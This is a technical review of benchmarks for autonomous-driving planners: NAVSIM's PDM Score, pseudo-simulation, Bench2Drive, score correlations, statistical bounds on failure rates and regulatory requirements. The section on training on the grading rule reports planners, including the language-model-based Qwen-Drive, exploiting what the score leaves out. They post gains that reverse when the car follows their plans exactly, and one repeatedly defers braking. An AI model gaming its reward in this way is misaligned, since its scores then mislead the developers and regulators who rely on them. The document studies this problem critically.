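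If every plan fails, a language model picks from fifteen manoeuvres, such as reversing and then passing an obstacle on the left. The checker tests the result, and if nothing passes, the car brakes. The published tests used 200 simulated routes from Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual situations, with the planner SparseDriveV2:

| Configuration | Driving score | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
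| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checker added | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better object detection added | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's exact scene data | 81.4 | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker alone removed almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because a car can do little except brake when the checker rejects its only plan. The recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking. Raising the pass mark reduces collisions but leaves more routes unfinished. On 34 of the routes, a pass mark of 0.84 eliminated collisions, but time ran out on 12 routes, compared with 2 at 0.43.

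The simulator pauses while the language model runs. One of the models tested, Opus 5, took a median of 4.7 seconds per request, and a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 47 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't show that the system can protect a vehicle in real time.

### Training on the rule that grades

The PDM Score is now used for both training and evaluation. DriveVer is trained on plans labelled with the score, and NAVSIM then evaluates DriveVer by the same score. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict the score and uses the prediction as a reward for planners. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a planner directly on the EPDMS rule, without human examples.

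A rule is a sensible way to train a planner to stay on the road, but a high score on that rule is then weaker evidence of good driving, because the planner may have learned to exploit whatever the rule leaves out. In *HAD* (2026), one planner scored 62.6 EPDMS when trained to stay close to the human's path and 87.8 when trained on the PDM Score. Some of that gain reflects safer driving as the rule measures it, since the no-collision subscore rose from 92.0 to 97.9, but more than half came from two comfort tests.

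Zhu and colleagues tested whether such gains survive a change in how the simulated car follows its plans. They used 288 difficult scenes in which the planner received new images and replanned every half-second. In one version, a tracking controller smoothed the motion. In the other, the car followed each plan exactly. Four of the planners had extra training with rewards based wholly or partly on PDM Score terms, and the fifth, TOAD, searches for a higher predicted score while driving. The table gives the resulting change in score, in points out of 100:

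| Planner | With a tracking controller | Following each plan exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive (2B) | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive (8B) | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

For three of the five planners, the benefit turned into a loss. When the car followed Qwen-Drive's plans exactly, it left the road in 26 scenes before the training and 111 after it. In an earlier run of the same kind, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually raised the speed again, which kept delaying the braking. A benchmark that scores each plan once can't detect this delay.

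The second column shows that the gains depended on a particular controller. It is not more realistic than the first, because no real car follows its plan exactly. NoRD and TOAD improved in both columns, so training or selecting on the score does not always backfire.

### An independent test

The evaluation of DriveReferee is only partly circular, because the official evaluator scored its choices using exact shapes, while DriveReferee uses five points on a grid. But both use the same tracking controller and vehicle model, so a fault in that shared code can affect both the checker and its score.

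Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in NAVSIM v2, described in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*. The software reconstructs the car's speed from its poses, both for the plan and for the human's drive. This calculation became unstable with one documented combination of software libraries. In one case it gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5. Simulated cars typically ended up kilometres off the road. Because the human's drive failed too, the filter for human violations excused the plan.

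A program that drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users then scored 79.6, above the human drivers' 74.0. When Wei and colleagues calculated the motion directly from the poses, the program scored 13.3 and the humans 88.9. Nobody knows how many published results the fault affected, since researchers rarely report their library versions. Running a "blind" program like this is an easy way to test any benchmark. If the program beats the human drivers, the score can't be evidence that a planner responds to traffic.

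The training reward can also differ from the score used for grading. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades plans with a standard score based on human ratings, which checks a plan only at three and five seconds. Training on that score would let a planner drift between those times, so the paper uses a reward that checks every second from one to five. The reward and the standard score still share the human ratings and the checks at three and five seconds.

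It also matters that thresholds are tuned on data separate from the test data. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that the first version of NAVSIM has no official validation set, so developers have to set aside whole drives from the training data for tuning, as Yu and colleagues did. The six pass marks for *AutoAgent0* were instead compared on routes from the same benchmark used to evaluate it, although that benchmark at least uses its own score.

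An independent test of DriveReferee could take plans that the on-board check passed, from drives not used for training or tuning, and use a different program to check the vehicle's whole footprint against a surveyed map. The test should report how many of the passed plans fail. If none of 1,000 independent plans failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

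## Whether good scores predict safe and lawful driving

A NAVSIM scene lasts four seconds, and the original NAVSIM always starts the planner from the human driver's position. An hour of real driving contains 900 such stretches, and each starts where the last one ended, which may be slightly to one side of where a human would have been. A good score therefore doesn't show how the planner behaves after drifting off the human's path, or how often a rare failure would occur over many hours.

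### Errors that build up

Suppose a car has 30 centimetres between its side and the kerb, and its planner makes a new plan every half-second. Each plan adds 1 centimetre of drift towards the kerb. If the planner also removes half of the existing offset each time, the offset never exceeds 2 centimetres. But a planner that has learned to continue whatever the car was doing might increase the offset by a fifth each time:

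new offset = 1.2 × old offset + 1 cm.

The offset is then about 16 centimetres after four seconds. The car touches the kerb after five and a half seconds and would be almost 1.9 metres off its path after ten. This growth is called compounding error. An open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path before every plan, so it measures the same 1 centimetre of drift for both planners.

Dauner and colleagues observed compounding error in nuPlan, the simulator built on recorded driving. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that receives the lane's centre line and the car's recent motion but no information about other road users. In one scene, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road.

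They also compared planners on nuPlan's two kinds of score. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's path. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and the software checks for collisions, road departures, progress and similar criteria. Both run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars react |
| --- | --- | --- |
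| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rule-based) | 38 | 77 |
| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 80 |

Apart from the recorded human drive, the planners that match the human best tend to drive worst. Changes to a single planner also improved its match to the human but made it drive worse. When Dauner and colleagues cut the maximum acceleration of the Intelligent Driver Model to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. Giving a simple version of PDM-Open two seconds of past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. This is probably because continuing the recent motion is usually right when a human produced it, but not when it includes the network's own mistakes.

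The last row of the table is a reason for caution about closed-loop tests themselves. The human's recorded drive scores 94 if the other cars repeat their recorded movements, but only 80 if they react, because the recording can't respond to traffic that has changed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, also points out that the reacting cars follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which could give an unfair advantage to a planner based on the same model.

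### Driving Score on Bench2Drive

nuPlan gives planners the exact map and the positions of other road users. Bench2Drive can also test planners that use cameras, because it runs in CARLA, a simulator that renders the street with computer graphics. It has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in. The main result is the Driving Score:

Driving Score = the average over all routes of (percentage of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …).

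Each p is the penalty factor for one infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs a red light and hits another car scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42, while a car that breaks no rules but gets stuck after 80% of the route scores 80. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which *BLUE* (2026) defines as the share of routes that a planner completes in time without a traffic violation.

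*SimLingo* (2025) notes that because penalties are multiplied, a car can score higher on a long route by stopping early. Suppose it has completed 60% of a route without an infraction and would hit two vehicles on the rest. It scores 60 if it stops, but only 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 if it finishes the route, since each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. Bench2Drive avoids this problem by using short routes.

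The short routes limit what the benchmark can show about long drives, though. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) says each route is about 150 metres long and contains one safety-critical situation. All 220 total roughly 33 kilometres, or little more than an hour of driving at 30 km/h. Planners may also have trained in some of the same simulated towns. Longer tests exist, including Longest6 v2, which *BLUE* uses to measure sustained driving.

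Closed-loop results are also noisy. Wang and colleagues estimate that one planner's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs. The programs that supply the example drives can also vary between runs. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two of these programs three times each through the same hard-braking scenario. The rule-based program drove identically every time, but the speed of the other, Think2Drive, varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second.

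Better knowledge of the scene doesn't guarantee a good closed-loop result. *Bench2Drive-Plan* gave five planners the simulator's exact map and object positions, and the best, PLUTO, succeeded on only 35.9% of routes. Replacing those inputs with features that a network extracted from camera images lowered PLUTO's Driving Score only from 64.7 to 61.4. Many of its failures therefore seem to come from planning rather than perception.

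### NAVSIM's own comparison

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers want to know how far they can rely on quicker ones. *NAVSIM* ran 151 planners through 396 difficult nuPlan scenarios and compared the PDM Score with nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop scores. The PDM Score correlated with the closed-loop score better than the open-loop score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner.

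This is good evidence against scoring plans by their distance from the human's path. It is weaker evidence that the PDM Score predicts good driving, because the PDM Score is a faster version of the same closed-loop score, with much the same tests for collisions, road departures and progress. The two scores could agree even if both failed to detect the same kinds of bad driving. The evidence is also limited because the 114 learned planners were variants of only two designs, with different inputs, sizes and training data, and all of them received the exact map and objects.

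The team also found that the PDM Score agreed more closely with the closed-loop score when they shortened the closed-loop drive from 15 seconds to 4. They acknowledge that a planner can have a high PDM Score and a low closed-loop score, because their test leaves out compounding errors and the reactions of other drivers.

### Pseudo-simulation

NAVSIM v2 tries to measure recovery from errors without running a full simulation. Cao and colleagues call the method pseudo-simulation. It has two stages of four seconds each, and the benchmark's developers prepare the second before they test any planner:

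1. They find where the human driver was after four seconds.
2. Around that point they place alternative starting positions, every half metre sideways up to 2 metres on each side, and every 5 metres along the road as far as the car could plausibly have travelled.
3. They give each position a heading and a recent motion taken from a similar human drive, and discard positions where the car would already be breaking a rule.
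4. They build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recorded images and use it to render what the cameras would have seen from each position.

The planner first plans from the real recording, and the simulated car follows that plan to an endpoint x̂. The planner then plans from every artificial position xᵢ. Positions close to x̂ count most:

wᵢ = exp(−|xᵢ − x̂|² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1.

The second-stage score is the weighted average of the scores from all the positions, and the total is the first-stage score multiplied by this average.

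Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 metres from one artificial position and 0.4 metres from another, with no others nearby. The weights are exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.95 and exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45. If the planner scores 1 from the nearer position and 0 from the other because it drives off the road, the second-stage score is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.45) ≈ 0.68. The total is then 0.9 × 0.68 ≈ 0.61, compared with 0.9 in a one-stage test.

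The second stage does expose planners that perform badly near the edge of the road. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that when its planner left the drivable area from an artificial position, the nearest corner of the car had started a median of 1.1 metres from the edge, compared with 1.6 metres from the other positions.

Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners on 244 recorded scenes with 4,164 artificial positions and compared the results with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. R², the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for, was 0.8 with two stages and 0.7 with one. If the closed-loop scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, adding the second stage reduces the typical error in predicting them from about 11 points to 9. This improvement is useful, and the two-stage test takes about 13 planner runs per scene, compared with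 80 for the closed-loop drive.

The comparison leaves out NAVSIM v2's scores for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan can't score these in closed loop. The R² of 0.8 therefore doesn't show whether a good traffic-light score predicts stopping at red lights. The planners in this comparison also worked from exact scene data, not from images. In a separate test of the artificial images, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real views and 61.0 on artificial views from the same positions, so the rendering itself seems to have little effect on the score. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

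### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues asked whether NAVSIM scores predict results in a different simulator. They collected published scores for planners that developers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and found eight with complete data:

| Planner | No collision | Progress | PDM Score | Driving Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
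| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With n planners and no ties,

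ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. SafeDrive is third by PDM Score and fifth by Driving Score, so its d is 2. Hydra-NeXt, VADv2, SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim each move by one place. The sum of squares is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the progress subscore and, allowing for ties, 0.45 for the collision subscore.

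Eight planners are far too few to establish that avoiding collisions in one test is a poor predictor of driving well in another. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the PDM Score, 0.30 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. These overlap too much to show which subscore is the better predictor. Removing just SafeDrive raises the collision figure from 0.45 to 0.67. The collision subscores also span less than two points, so small differences decide the ranking.

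The overall rank correlation of 0.90 depends partly on the three weakest planners, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE, which come last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, which a developer would want to choose between, the correlation is only 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas. Multiplying only the collision, drivable-area and progress subscores gives 0.90 again, as does adding only the drivable-area and progress subscores. They conclude that time to collision and comfort add little for ranking current planners. It is at least as likely that eight planners are too few to show a difference between reasonable formulas.

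### Why SafeDrive dropped

SafeDrive has the best collision subscore of the eight planners, yet four planners score higher on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They say SafeDrive avoids trouble by driving slowly, which lowers its NAVSIM score only slightly but brings repeated "too slow" penalties of 0.7 in closed-loop testing.

The table doesn't support this well. SafeDrive's progress subscore is 84.3, higher than those of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which overtake it. Wang and colleagues state that their Driving Scores follow the Bench2Drive rules, which leave out the penalty for slow driving and report speed separately. *SimLingo* describes the rules the same way. The penalty lowers Hydra-NeXt's score from 73.9 to 65.9. Either SafeDrive's score includes the penalty and isn't comparable with the others, or it leaves the penalty out and the penalty can't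 explain the drop.

Another possible cause is that the two scores come from different networks. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), the NAVSIM version uses three cameras and plans four seconds ahead, while the Bench2Drive version uses four cameras and plans three seconds ahead. The developers also trained the Bench2Drive version on simulated drives. Published scores can differ even for planners with the same name on the same benchmark. UniAD's Driving Score is 45.8 in *SafeDrive* but 38.7 in *Bench2Drive-Plan*. SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt, so a difference that size could account for much of its fall.

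A better study would run the same unchanged planners, including many strong ones with similar scores, through both kinds of test several times. Until someone does that, the evidence supports using the PDM Score to discard poor planners, but not to decide which of two good ones is safer.

### From 12,146 scenes to hours of driving

Showing that a planner is safe is harder than ranking it against others, because safety depends on how often it fails. The full version of DriveReferee, by Yu and colleagues, has a drivable-area score of 98.64% on NAVSIM's standard test set of 12,146 scenes. In the other 1.36%, about 165 scenes, the car left the mapped road. The scenes total 13.5 hours, so the car left the road about once every five minutes.

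Suppose a future planner had no departures at all. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If each scene has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of passing n scenes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, a perfect score on all 12,146 scenes in the benchmark could not rule out a planner that leaves the road in about 0.025% of such scenes, or one in roughly 4,050. At four seconds per scene, that is one failure per 4.5 hours of such driving.

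The real uncertainty is larger because the scenes are not independent. Several can come from the same drive and share the same junction, weather and parked cars. If the scenes came in groups of ten that always passed or failed together, the test set would hold only about 1,215 independent trials, and the bound would be one failure per 27 minutes.

NAVSIM's scenes, however, are harder than ordinary driving, because the team removed the easy ones. If one in ten four-second stretches of ordinary driving is as hard as these scenes, and the planner never fails in the rest, the bound of one failure per 4.5 hours becomes one per 45 hours. A proper conversion would require knowing how common each kind of hard scene is where the car will drive.

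Enlarging the test set strengthens the evidence only slowly. A developer would need 30,000 hours without a road departure, or 27 million independent four-second scenes, to show with the same confidence that a planner leaves the road less than once in 10,000 hours. Changing the planner afterwards would weaken the result, because the evidence comes from the old version.

### Crashes on real roads

A fleet of driverless cars can collect that much driving, and the results reflect problems that a benchmark leaves out, such as faulty sensors, bad maps and people behaving strangely. Operators usually compare their fleet's injury crashes per kilometre with an estimate for human drivers in the same area.

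Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million kilometres on the streets where a fleet operates. They would have about 200 in 100 million kilometres. If the fleet has 40 in the same distance, its rate is 80% lower, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 86% from random variation alone. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but errors in the human estimate might explain part of it, since people don't report every minor crash and the fleet may avoid bad weather or difficult roads.

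The same distance provides much weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers cause eight deaths per billion kilometres, an equally dangerous fleet would be expected to cause 0.8 deaths over 100 million kilometres and would have a 45% chance of causing none.

A low crash rate is the most direct evidence available that a vehicle is safe, but it reflects the whole vehicle and how its operator runs it, so it can't show how much a trajectory check contributed. It is also weak evidence of lawful driving, because most violations don't end in a crash. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026, for example, hurt nobody, so a count of injury crashes would omit them.

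In October 2025, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after a video showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The same month, it opened another into Tesla's driver-assistance software, following reports of cars running red lights and driving against the traffic. The PDM Score can miss a violation like Waymo's because it has no term for the law against passing a stopped school bus. A car can break that law while staying on the mapped road, hitting nobody and making excellent progress.

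Such investigations find kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They don't produce a failure rate, because they start from complaints and videos, and nobody has counted how often the cars behaved correctly.

### What regulators ask a maker to show

Laws on automated driving generally regulate how the vehicle drives, not its individual plans. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the system, when active, to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. UN working groups have since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems that require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

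Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. It also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully from the second half of 2027.

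A benchmark score could be one piece of evidence under rules like these, but it doesn't measure the risk of an infraction. It averages over scenes that weren't chosen to represent a particular city, and it doesn't test compliance with speed limits or stop signs. A maker could estimate that risk better by checking its own fleet's logs against formalised traffic rules, like those of Maierhofer and colleagues, and reporting the violations of each rule.

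A failure rate per kilometre suits speeding, because there is nearly always a speed limit, but it is misleading for stopped school buses, because the long distances driven between them make the rate look tiny. For school buses, the maker should report failures per encounter instead. If a fleet had met 300 stopped school buses and stopped for every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.
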